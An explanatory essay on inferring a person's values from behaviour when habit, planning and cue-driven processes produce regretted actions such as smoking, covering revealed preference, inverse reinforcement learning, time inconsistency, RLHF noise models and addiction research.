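# Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour when several decision processes drive it and some produce regretted actions

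## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour, and why do regretted actions make it hard?

Preference inference means working out what a person values by watching what they do. Economists use it to estimate demand and judge policies, cognitive scientists to explain how people understand one another, and computer scientists to build machines that act on their users' wishes. Most of this work assumes that people, by and large, do what they want to do, but some actions fit that assumption badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regards the smoking as regrettable. After a month of watching, an observer could predict almost every cigarette, including the one with the morning coffee. The observer would then put cigarettes near the top of a list of what this person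 values, and the person would disagree.

A craving and a considered plan can both influence whether a person smokes a cigarette. Each is a decision process, meaning a mechanism in the person that evaluates options and can drive action. An observer sees only the resulting action.

Regret is common among smokers, but not universal. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) analysed a 2014 national survey in which 1,331 current smokers in the United States said whether they would start again if they had it to do over. It counted a "no" as regret, and 71.5% answered no. Only 13.4% had no desire to quit, yet 61.8% had made no attempt in the past year. The question was about starting, however, and a person can regret having started while thinking that, now that they are addicted, tonight's cigarette is worth having. Estimates also depend on the questions used. In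 Norway, public bodies had put the share of daily smokers who want to quit at about 70%, but *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021*, which combined several questions into one index, placed only a third of smokers in that group and found about half uninterested. Some smokers are therefore content and others reluctant, and two people who both smoke twenty cigarettes a day can have opposite views of what they are doing.

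### Revealed preference

Economists have traditionally treated choices as direct evidence of preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces this approach to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to remove utility from economics because nobody could measure it. Samuelson used only observable choices. If a person picks X when Y is also available, the observer records that X is at least as good as Y for that person. The main test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who chooses X when Y is available must not choose Y over X from another menu containing both. Houthakker and Afriat later reintroduced utility by showing that when choices satisfy suitable consistency conditions, a utility function exists that generates them, and an economist can construct one from a finite record of purchases.

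Beck distinguishes several things that "revealed preference" has since come to mean. It can be a research programme for deriving utility functions from choice data, a claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, or a claim that preferences simply are patterns in choice. On the last view, the smoker prefers to smoke, and an observer who infers this from the smoking cannot be wrong. Beck rejects that view, partly because choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. For example, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. Whatever preferences are, this seems decisive against inferring them from choices without further assumptions. The smoker is a harder case, because smokers may know exactly what they are smoking.

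The consistency tests don't separate regretted choices from others either. A smoker who takes a cigarette whenever one is offered satisfies the weak axiom, and sensible people sometimes violate it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate the axiom, though she has nothing to regret.

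The smoker's example casts doubt on inferring people's welfare from their choices. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists before the rise of behavioural economics broadly agreed that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant context and revealed in choice, and they used those preferences to measure welfare. Forecasting tobacco sales doesn't require a link between choice and welfare, but helping the smoker does.

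### Inverse reinforcement learning

Smoking is also a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. Such a series is a sequential decision problem, usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts. The *states* are the situations the person can be in, such as having a packet within reach an hour after the last cigarette. The *actions* are what the person can do in each state, such as smoke, wait or throw the packet away. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, expressing how much it is worth to the person. There is usually also a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A *policy* specifies what the person does in every state.

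Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed actions, whereas the forward problem is to find the best policy for a given reward function. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

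To infer rewards from actions, the learner needs an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this assumption the behavioural model and describe IRL as inverting it. The simplest behavioural model is that people always take the best action available. Regretted actions make inference hard because they can violate this model.

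Economists have also been inferring preferences from behaviour since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and its machine learning counterpart, and find that the two fields have converged on nearly the same mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price, while machine learning researchers mostly want to train a machine from human demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting route recommendations improved on earlier ones by 16 to 24%. Route choice suits the method because few drivers are tempted to take a slower road.

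### Reading values off noisy choices

Real people do not take the best action every time, even by their own lights, so most behavioural models add some randomness. The usual form is softmax choice, in which a person picks better options more often but not always:

P(action) = exp(α × value of action) / sum over all options of exp(α × value of option)

The number α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When α is zero, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they come closer to always choosing the option with the highest value. In a sequential problem, the value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later.

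Softmax choice fits naturally with Bayesian inference. The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it:

P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Suppose a person can smoke or abstain, and a learner considers two candidate reward functions. An enthusiast values smoking at 1 and abstaining at 0, while a would-be quitter has the reverse values. With α = 1, and ignoring future consequences, the enthusiast smokes with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or about 0.73, and the would-be quitter with probability 0.27. If the learner initially considers the two equally likely, seeing the person smoke one cigarette raises the probability of the enthusiast to 73%. Each further cigarette multiplies the odds by 2.72, so after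 five in a row the probability is above 99%.

A short run of regretted actions can overturn even a strong prior. Suppose the person has told the learner that they want to quit, and the learner starts out 99% sure that they do. Ten cigarettes in a row multiply the odds that the person is an enthusiast by about 22,000, so the learner ends up more than 99% sure that the conversation was misleading.

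Whether that is a mistake depends on the kind of error the person makes. Suppose the person is a would-be quitter whose only failing is the randomness in the formula. Over 100 occasions, they smoke about 27 times and abstain about 73 times. Each cigarette shifts the odds away from the right answer, and each abstention shifts them back by the same factor. Abstentions are far more common, so the random errors average out with more data and the learner finds the right answer.

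If the person's values stay the same but a craving drives the action, so that they smoke on 90 occasions out of 100, the evidence favours the enthusiast by 80 factors of 2.72, and another year of observation would add more. If the learner estimates the size of the preference instead of choosing between two candidates, the softmax formula gives it as the logarithm of the ratio of frequencies, which is log(90/10), or about 2.2 in favour of smoking. That reward function reproduces the 90% exactly, so it predicts the cigarettes as well as any model could, but it has the sign of the person's preference wrong. The error is systematic. The learner considered no behavioural model in which a craving could cause smoking, so it had to count the cigarettes as evidence of value. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the true link between rewards and actions is not among those the learner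 considers.

Evans and colleagues point out that human departures from optimal choice are mostly systematic, resulting from persistent false beliefs, poor planning and biases. The two research traditions interpret the randomness in softmax choice differently, but neither allows for errors that repeatedly go in the same direction. In dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, and choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them, such as a passing mood. Under this interpretation, smoking a cigarette is never a mistake. The early Bayesian work on IRL treats the randomness as error, but as unstructured error scattered around the optimal choice.

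Softmax choice remains the standard model in current machine learning. When developers train a language model on human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and a program infers a reward function from the comparisons. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers usually use one fixed parameter for how noisy all this feedback is, which treats hasty and considered judgements as equally reliable. Developers can't avoid the difficulty by leaving out the behavioural model because, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes, any method that learns rewards from people contains a model of them, whether or not its designers gave it much thought.

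### Plans that people abandon

Time inconsistency is a systematic error in which a person makes a plan and then abandons it when the time comes, without having learned anything new. The best-known model of it is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

Suppose a person chooses between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, with k = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved 30 days into the future, the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the person now prefers to wait for the larger sum. Nine days before the $100 is due, the two values are equal at 10 each. After that the person prefers the $100, even though the amounts and dates have not changed. A more patient person, with k below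 0.1, would still choose the $110 on the day the $100 is due.

Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics and IRL, cannot produce this reversal. It multiplies value by the same fraction for every day of delay, so the ratio between the discounted values of the two payments stays constant however far off they are. Skalse and Abate cite an old result that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to time inconsistency.

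*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reviews the evidence on how well hyperbolic discounting describes people's choices. It recounts a study by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked people to choose between a healthy and an unhealthy snack for the following week, then offered the choice again when the snacks were at hand. People chose the healthy snack more often in advance. Other studies have challenged the hyperbolic account of such reversals, but the exact curve matters less for inferring preferences than the reversal itself. *It will be worth it, in the end* shows that a rival formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, predicts the same reversal.

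A time-inconsistent person's behaviour also depends on whether they foresee their later change of mind. A *naive* person does not, and plans as though they will still prefer the same plan later. A *sophisticated* person predicts the change correctly and plans around it. Skalse and Abate give an example, again with k = 1 but with steps in place of days. Before discounting, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

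The naive person buys the membership and never exercises. The sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy, to avoid wasting the fee. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will be baffled by the naive person's purchase, since a consistent person who meant to go home would have saved the money. The observer may conclude that the person likes owning the card or behaves at random. The sophisticated person's choice seems easier to explain but is perhaps more misleading, because it looks like a lack of interest in exercise. Yet both people ranked exercising highest before the first step.

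Neither ranking is obviously the true one. Skalse and Abate observe that once preferences change over time, one policy is no longer unambiguously better than another. Here, the best policy is to exercise by the standards of the person at the counter, but to go home by the standards of the same person in the changing room. The discounting formula gives no reason to favour the first ranking, although most readers will side with the person at the counter, just as most smokers would side with their own plan from the night before. A proof in the IRL literature shows that, in general, behaviour alone cannot determine what a person values.

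### Two meanings of regret

Regret in the everyday sense, the feeling or judgement that one should have acted otherwise, seems the natural evidence to use here. Machine learning papers also use the word for the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward obtained. Calling that gap *performance loss* keeps the two senses distinct. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the usual way, as the total reward the best fixed action would have earned over the whole period minus the total the person's actions earned.

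Performance loss and the feeling of regret can differ completely. In the earlier example, the person smoked on 90 of 100 occasions. Under the would-be quitter's reward function, the performance loss is 90, one for each cigarette. Under the enthusiast's, it is 10, one for each occasion on which the person didn't smoke. Performance loss is always relative to a reward function, so a learner can't use it to determine which reward function is right. The feeling of regret doesn't depend on which reward function the learner chooses. It is a fact about the person, and the person can report it, though it may be mistaken like any other judgement.

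Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They assume that the person's average performance loss shrinks towards zero over time. A learner who sees only the actions can then find good ones by copying whatever the person did last. The learner's total loss stays within one unit of the limit assumed for the person's total loss. Recovering the full reward function, as opposed to a good action, is impossible in general under this assumption. Copying the last action is sensible for the film viewer, but for someone who has smoked for thirty years and wanted to stop for twenty of them, it would mean choosing to keep smoking. The guarantee doesn't cover this smoker because it holds only for people whose behaviour drifts towards what they value, and the smoker's behaviour hasn't changed.

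Both traditions that Rawat and Rust survey assume people are rational when inferring their preferences. Rawat and Rust note that people are not perfect optimisers, since programs can beat every human at chess and Go. Yet they find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people of limited rationality, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs. False belief does play some part in smoking; Nayak and colleagues cite studies in which smokers underestimated their personal risk. But plenty of smokers know the risk and could make a good plan for quitting. Another possible explanation for their smoking is that it is driven by a different process from the one that makes the plan. Neuroscientists commonly distinguish three controllers in the brain that can each drive an action.

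## How can one person's decision processes produce an action the person regrets?

In a 2011 chapter, "Models of value and choice", the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan described three controllers of behaviour: planning, habit and a set of inborn reactions to good and bad things. In his account, each controller evaluates the options in its own way and contributes to the final choice. A person can regret an action driven by any of the three, including one driven by a habit that served them well for years. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, quotes the chapter at length and asks whether human values might come from just one of the three.

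### Planning and caching

The *model-based* controller is the reflective process in this scheme. It uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, along with the agent's current value for each outcome. It finds the best action by searching forward through the possible sequences of actions. The computation required grows quickly as the search goes deeper. With two actions at each step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing 1,024 sequences.

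The *model-free* controller does no searching. It stores, or caches, one number for each action in each situation, summarising how well that action has turned out so far. After each experience, the number moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Daw (2016) combines this rule with softmax choice over the stored values. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. According to the standard theory, the brain chemical dopamine signals this error.

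Dayan uses a lever that delivers cheese to show how the two controllers can disagree. Suppose cheese is worth 5 to a rat, and a chain beside the lever delivers grain worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of zero, the first press raises the lever's stored value to 1, the second raises it to 1.8, and after 20 presses it is 4.94. The chain's stored value settles near 2. Planning and caching both favour the lever.

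Now someone poisons the cheese. The rat eats a piece elsewhere in its cage and falls ill, so cheese is now worth −5 to it. The model-based controller combines this new value with the fact that the lever gives cheese, and switches to the chain. The model-free controller still stores 4.94 for the lever and 2 for the chain, because eating cheese elsewhere changes neither number. The rat would have to press the lever and eat the poisoned cheese twice before the lever's stored value fell below 2, first to 2.95 and then to 1.36.

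The same thing can happen when the change lies several steps ahead. In another set of slides, Daw considers a choice between two places, A and B, each offering two outcomes. At first, the best outcome is worth 5 in A and 2 in B. The outcomes then change, so that the best is worth 1 in A and 5 in B. Recomputing the values reverses the ranking, but the stored values are still 5 for A and 2 for B. Dayan and Berridge call model-free values "free-floating" because they can become detached from any specific outcome.

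Psychologists test for this detachment with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then make the food undesirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. They then return the rat to the lever and count the presses, usually without delivering food, so that the rat cannot learn anything new during the test. Two old theories predict opposite results (Drummond and Niv, 2024). Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which action produces which outcome, so the rat should press less. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a direct link between a situation and a response, so the rat should keep pressing.

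Early experiments supported both theories, depending on how long the training lasted. Rats pressed less for the devalued food after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training. Brain damage can change this pattern. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, keep pressing even after moderate training, whereas rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deeper inside, still press less after long training. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli review this kind of evidence in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* and describe the neural systems as at least partly distinct.

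A smoker who learns of a heart condition can quickly lower the value they give a cigarette when planning. The habit of lighting up after coffee depends on a separate stored value, which changes only as they smoke more cigarettes. Most of those will be as pleasant as before, and the harm arrives years later, too late for the rule that updates stored values to connect it to any particular cigarette. The habit could therefore stay strong for decades even if the smoker never judged it worthwhile.

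### Approach and withdrawal

Dayan's remaining controller is *Pavlovian*. It produces approach towards good things and withdrawal from bad ones, whether or not this helps. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour describe these responses as powerful but inflexible, and specified in advance by evolution. An animal can learn that a new sight or sound predicts food, but its response to that prediction is largely fixed.

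As evidence, Dayan cites an experiment reported in *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986). Hershberger placed 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a familiar food cup, which a machine moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so a 5 cm step towards the food widened the gap by 5 cm. To eat, these chicks had to walk away from the cup and let it catch up. For the 20 control chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

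Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food on each trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it. The control chicks succeeded on 99% of trials when the cup moved alone and 94% when the surroundings moved too. The chicks that had to walk away from the food succeeded on 35% and 22%. When Hershberger then switched the machine off, all four groups reached the food at least 96% of the time, so the failures were not due to weak legs or a lack of appetite.

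Dayan writes that animals "cannot help but approach" the food in this situation, which is a little too strong. One chick in the hardest condition learned to sidestep along the alley with its head up, ignoring the cup and watching a piece of glitter tape above it. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials, though whenever it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away like the others. Among the chicks for which only the cup moved, all but one learned at some stage to walk to the right spot from the furthest starting point. They then got worse because the sight of food kept disrupting this solution. They began turning towards the food too early and spent their trials chasing it up and down the alley.

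Hershberger attributes the result to a feedback loop rather than to Pavlovian learning. On his account, walking towards something normally shrinks the gap, but reversing the feedback makes the same loop keep widening it. The experiment shows that approach can persist when it is self-defeating, but not which mechanism is responsible.

Pavlovian influences also affect actions that people and animals have learned for other reasons. A tone that predicts food can make a rat press a food lever more vigorously, even though the tone and the lever never appeared together in training. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. *When cues take the wheel*, a review covering alcohol use, binge eating, gambling and internet gaming, finds that such cues can strengthen an action, bias the choice between actions or capture attention regardless of the person's current goals. For a smoker,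 the smell of someone else's cigarette may do all three at once.

### One reward function or several

All of this can happen even when the controllers have the same goals. Dayan stresses that even when they share one utility function for outcomes (here, a reward function), "the choices they express can be quite different". In the cheese example, both controllers started from the fact that the rat liked cheese, and both would count illness against it, but only one used up-to-date information. The chicks' approach also served the ordinary goal of eating, and it would have worked in any normal alley.

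This kind of regret resembles regret over a factual mistake. The person wanted the same thing throughout, but one of the decision processes relied on old information or applied a rule that usually works but failed in this case. Muehlhauser takes this as a hint that people may have a "hidden" utility function that the simpler processes obscure, though he says nobody knows whether the model-based system uses a coherent one.

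Other models give the processes different goals. Pennesi describes a hot self and a cold self whose preferences may conflict. A cue arouses the hot self and gives it more weight at the moment of choice. In one example, a picture of a starving child arouses a more altruistic self and prompts a donation. Suppose the hot self values donating at 10 and the cold self values it at −2, counting the money lost. If the hot self has a weight of 0.1, donating is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the person keeps the money. If the picture raises the weight to 0.3, donating is worth 1.6, and the person gives.

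The person might regret donating, or might look back on a day without the picture and regret having walked past, so the donation isn't obviously the mistake. An observer trying to infer the person's values faces a different task here than in Dayan's account. If the controllers share a reward function, the observer has one function to find, and the habitual choices are unreliable evidence of it. If two selves have different reward functions, the observer could learn both perfectly and still have to decide how much each should count.

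Better information could in principle distinguish caching from conflicting goals. Once the rat has eaten enough poisoned cheese at the lever, the lever's stored value falls and the controllers agree, whereas two selves with different goals would go on disagreeing however much they learned. Ordinary observation of smokers doesn't show which explanation is right. Many still crave cigarettes after learning all about the risks, which fits conflicting goals. It also fits caching, since stored values change with experience of the action and not with facts learned elsewhere.

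### How the conflict is settled

When the controllers favour different actions, the process that determines which one drives behaviour is called arbitration. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) start from the different strengths of the two learned controllers. Planning makes efficient use of limited experience, because one new fact can change the value of every action it affects. Caching needs much more experience but is computationally simple. They propose that the brain weighs the controllers by their uncertainty, so that the one likely to be more accurate drives the action.

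A toy calculation shows how this could turn a plan into a habit. Suppose search errors give planned values an error variance of 1 regardless of practice, while cached values have an error variance of 10/n after n attempts. Planning is more accurate until the tenth attempt, when the two are equal, and caching is more accurate after that. This matches the early rat experiments, in which moderately trained animals responded to devaluation and extensively trained ones did not.

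The rule makes sense on average but fails in the poisoned-cheese case. The lever's long, consistent record makes its cached value appear very reliable, even though the whole record predates the poisoning.

Later accounts also consider the time and effort that thinking takes. Daw's slides cite 2011 work by Keramati and colleagues, who treat the choice of controller as a decision with its own benefits and drawbacks, and note that deliberation is worth little to someone highly practised at a stable task. Suppose a stored ranking is wrong on one occasion in 100, and following it then yields the poisoned cheese's −5 instead of the grain's 2, a loss of 7. Planning every time would gain an average of 0.07 per occasion, before counting the effort. If the time and effort of planning are equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the agent does better by following the habit, even though it will eat the poison about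 once in 100 occasions.

The agent would then have good reason to regret the meal but not to change the rule that led to it. Someone who drives to their old office on the first morning of a new job is in the same position. Most people would laugh at the mistake without wanting to plan every commute from scratch. A smoker who wants to quit is different, because the habit is wrong every day rather than one time in 100. Cost-benefit arbitration between habit and planning predicts that the smoker will start deliberating more. If they don't, something else must be preventing planning from controlling the action.

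### Wanting and liking

One possible cause of regretted actions is a distorted stored value. The lever's stored value of 4.94 was accurate before the poisoning, but drugs may produce stored values that were never accurate. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *wanting*, the impulse to get something, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together for ordinary goods but can separate in addiction.

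Bernheim and Rangel (2005), two economists looking for a theory of addiction, review the evidence in *From neuroscience to public policy*. In one series of experiments, researchers gave animals, often monkeys, a cue followed a few seconds later by a reward. At first the animals' dopamine neurons fired when the reward arrived. With experience they fired at the cue instead, in proportion to the size of the expected reward, and no longer fired when the reward arrived. The firing therefore seems to reflect a forecast of the reward more than pleasure in it.

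Other experiments changed dopamine activity directly. Rats make different faces when they taste something sweet or sour, which gives researchers a rough measure of liking. Activating or suppressing the dopamine system did not change these reactions. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine signals, increased the rats' wanting but not their liking. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not change the pleasure that amphetamine and nicotine users reported. Bernheim and Rangel also cite Olds and Milner, who wired rats so that pressing a lever stimulated the dopamine system. The rats pressed it 5,000 to 10,000 times in an hour, ignored food and water, and endured painful shocks to reach the lever.

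According to Bernheim and Rangel, addictive drugs exaggerate the forecast because they trigger dopamine directly, whether or not they give pleasure. The caching rule shows why experience might not correct this. Suppose a dose gives pleasure worth 1, but the drug's direct effect adds 4 to the prediction error every time. The stored value will rise until the error is zero (1 + 4 − value = 0), so it settles at 5. The forecast is then five times the pleasure, and further doses keep it there, whereas two bad meals were enough to correct the forecast for the poisoned cheese.

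Strong evidence that someone wants something is therefore weaker evidence that they enjoy it. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a more recent review, also separates wanting from liking and notes that drug cues can trigger craving even when the person expects less pleasure. People also value things other than enjoyment. For example, many people value finishing a marathon even though they don't enjoy the last hour.

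### Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction

Bernheim and Rangel (2004) turned these findings into a formal model in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*. Its premises are that drug use among addicts is frequently a mistake, that past use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger further mistakes, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it. At any moment, the person is in one of two modes. In the *cold* mode, they choose their most preferred alternative, taking into account how it will affect their later behaviour. In the *hot* mode, they use the drug regardless of their preferences.

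The chance of entering the hot mode depends partly on the person's addictive state, a summary of past use. Using tends to raise the state and abstaining tends to lower it. The chance also depends on lifestyle, such as going to a bar, staying at home or entering a residential clinic. In simplified form, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max over lifestyles of [p × U + (1 − p) × max(U, A)]

Here p is the probability of entering the hot mode, U is the value of using and A is the value of abstaining. Both values include the discounted value of the state that follows, and p, U and A all depend on the state and the lifestyle. With probability 1 − p the person is in the cold mode and takes the better option. With probability p they are in the hot mode and use, even if A is larger. The same reward function determines U and A in both modes, so the hot mode changes the person's actions but not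 their preferences.

In the model, a person can manage their own behaviour by avoiding situations that make drug use more likely. Suppose an evening at a bar is worth 3, an evening at home is worth 1, and using the drug lowers the value of either by 6 once later consequences are included. Early on, the chance of entering the hot mode and using the drug is 0.2 at the bar and 0.04 at home. The expected value is 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.8 for the bar and 0.76 for home, so the person goes out. After years of use, the chances have risen to 0.5 and 0.1. The expected value is now 0 for the bar and 0.4 for home, so the person stays in, even though their taste for bars hasn't changed.

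In the terms used for time inconsistency, this person is sophisticated, meaning that they foresee their own lapses. Bernheim and Rangel argue that many addicts are sophisticated in this sense. Some check into locked clinics so that they can't act on the cravings they expect. Others take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol physically unpleasant. Users also cut their consumption when they expect prices to rise. A textbook consistent chooser would never pay to remove an option, so the use of locked clinics is hard to explain without something like a hot mode. The response to expected prices suggests that the cold mode controls behaviour at least some of the time.

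The model also has to account for failed attempts to quit. Bernheim and Rangel report that, in 2000, 41% of American smokers stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Many relapses came after the worst of the withdrawal, when the hardest part of quitting was over. Addicts often describe their past use as a mistake, and some do so while using.

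The best natural evidence for the role of cues comes from American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War. They relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the period. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that these men met fewer reminders of drug use once they were home. That is plausible, but many of the soldiers had presumably started using drugs because of the war, so they may also have relapsed less because that reason was gone.

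It is not entirely clear how the hot mode works. An earlier version of the theory, in Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), explained it as a failure of attention, in which cues focus the person on the drug and its high so that they never properly consider the alternatives. By 2005, the main explanation was that the person overestimates the pleasure the drug will bring. Bernheim and Rangel contrast both explanations with the work of the economist George Loewenstein, who assumes that people in a hot mode apply a "false" utility function. The person uses the drug under all three explanations, so an observer could not tell from a record of drug use which one was right. Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea of two "selves" or sets of preferences, but they base this on neuroscience and not on the choices their model explains.

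Their model also treats some use as rational. A person might smoke one cigarette at noon in the cold mode because it is worth it to them, and another at six in the hot mode even though it isn't. This middle position has some appeal because researchers are divided over addiction. Holton and Berridge (2014) describe one camp that sees addiction as a brain disease, citing how self-destructive addicts' behaviour can be. The other camp sees it as ordinary choice, and points out that addicts often respond normally to incentives and that most overcome their addictions by their mid-thirties, often with little help.

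People may make mistakes in the cold mode as well as the hot one. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* distinguishes two ways in which an automatic process can defeat a person's considered preferences. In the first, the reflective process fails to engage or fails to override the impulse, and the person may feel the conflict. In the second, the automatic process distorts the information that the reflective process uses, so the person thinks the matter over and concludes that a cigarette is a good idea. That choice would look deliberate to an observer, and the person could give reasons for it.

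### Are the processes really separate?

Some researchers accept that habits exist but deny that they involve stored values. In a 2019 model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, a habit grows through repetition, regardless of reward. Each time an agent performs an action in a given situation, the strength of that action's habit moves towards 1 and the strengths of the alternatives move towards 0.

Both theories predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing for poisoned cheese, at least for a while. If no cheese arrives, the caching rule reduces the lever's value from 4.94 to 1.62 in five presses, which is below the value of the chain. Under the repetition rule, the same five presses strengthen the habit, and only the planner's influence can stop it. A habit that comes from a cached value is evidence that the action was once rewarded, whereas one built by repetition is evidence only that the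 person did the same thing many times, perhaps because a road was closed or an employer insisted.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, borrow this scheme to make virtual characters behave more like people. They drew up a list of 571 everyday habits from published studies and gave each character a selection, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each habit. The character chooses the action with the highest total of

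planning weight × planned value + habit weight × habit strength

The weights on planning and habit add up to 1, and stress, mental depletion or a heavy cognitive load shifts weight towards habit. Suppose smoking has a planned value of 0.3 and a habit strength of 0.8, while refraining has a planned value of 0.8 and no habit strength. With a planning weight of 0.7, refraining scores 0.56 and smoking 0.45, so the person refrains. If stress reduces the planning weight to 0.42, smoking scores 0.59 and refraining 0.34, so the person smokes, even though the planned values haven't changed. Bao and colleagues tested their characters on 94 participants and found them more believable than earlier ones, but this doesn't show that the characters work as a brain does.

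A more radical doubt is whether brains store the values of actions at all. The main alternative is a policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens the tendency to perform an action after good results and weakens it after bad ones. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that such an agent can act without consulting a value but still needs one to learn, because it has to judge whether a result was good. They trace this need to the assumption that behaviour maximises reward, which both kinds of model share. If they are right, researchers should examine that assumption, because replacing one algorithm with another will not settle the dispute.

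Others explain apparently fast and slow processes with a single mechanism. In an evidence-accumulation model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the running total reaches a threshold for one of them. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and −1 and the noise is standard. If the evidence favours one option at an average rate of 2, the person chooses it 98% of the time and takes about 0.48 time units to decide. If the rate is only 0.5, the person chooses it 73% of the time and takes about 0.92 time units. The quick choices in this example come from a clear preference, not an impulsive process. A habit could be just a starting point closer to one threshold.

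This explanation accounts well for the speed of choices, but less well for the lesion experiments, in which damage to one region removes the response to devaluation and damage to another preserves it. An evidence-accumulation model could include a source of evidence for each region, but then the disagreement would be partly about whether to call those sources separate processes.

Studies of people have given mixed results. The habit theory of addiction, which *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* attributes to Robbins and Everitt, holds that compulsive use develops as control by goals weakens and control by learned cues grows. If so, people with alcohol addiction should plan less than others in laboratory tasks. *Addiction as Learned Behavior Patterns* reports that Sebold and colleagues found this difference but failed to replicate it in a larger sample, and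 that Voon and colleagues did not find it. Arousal also doesn't reliably make people short-sighted. *Erotic cue exposure increases neural reward responses without modulating temporal discounting* found that erotic cues did not change how much healthy volunteers discounted delayed rewards, although their neural reward responses increased. This counts against the broad idea that any exciting picture puts people in a different mode, but it is weak evidence against Bernheim and Rangel, whose hot mode depends on cues that past drug use has made potent. Some short-sighted choices, such as saving too little for retirement over many years, involve no excitement.

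The people who did most to develop the distinction have long supported it only with qualifications. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes reflective and reflexive choice as the ends of what is probably a spectrum. Bao and colleagues (2026) present several control systems as the common belief in cognitive neuroscience, but Fox and Loewenstein (2025) describe the representation of action values as extensively debated. The evidence seems good that behaviour can be more or less sensitive to its consequences, and that different brain circuits contribute to this. There is much weaker evidence for three self-contained controllers that take turns directing behaviour.

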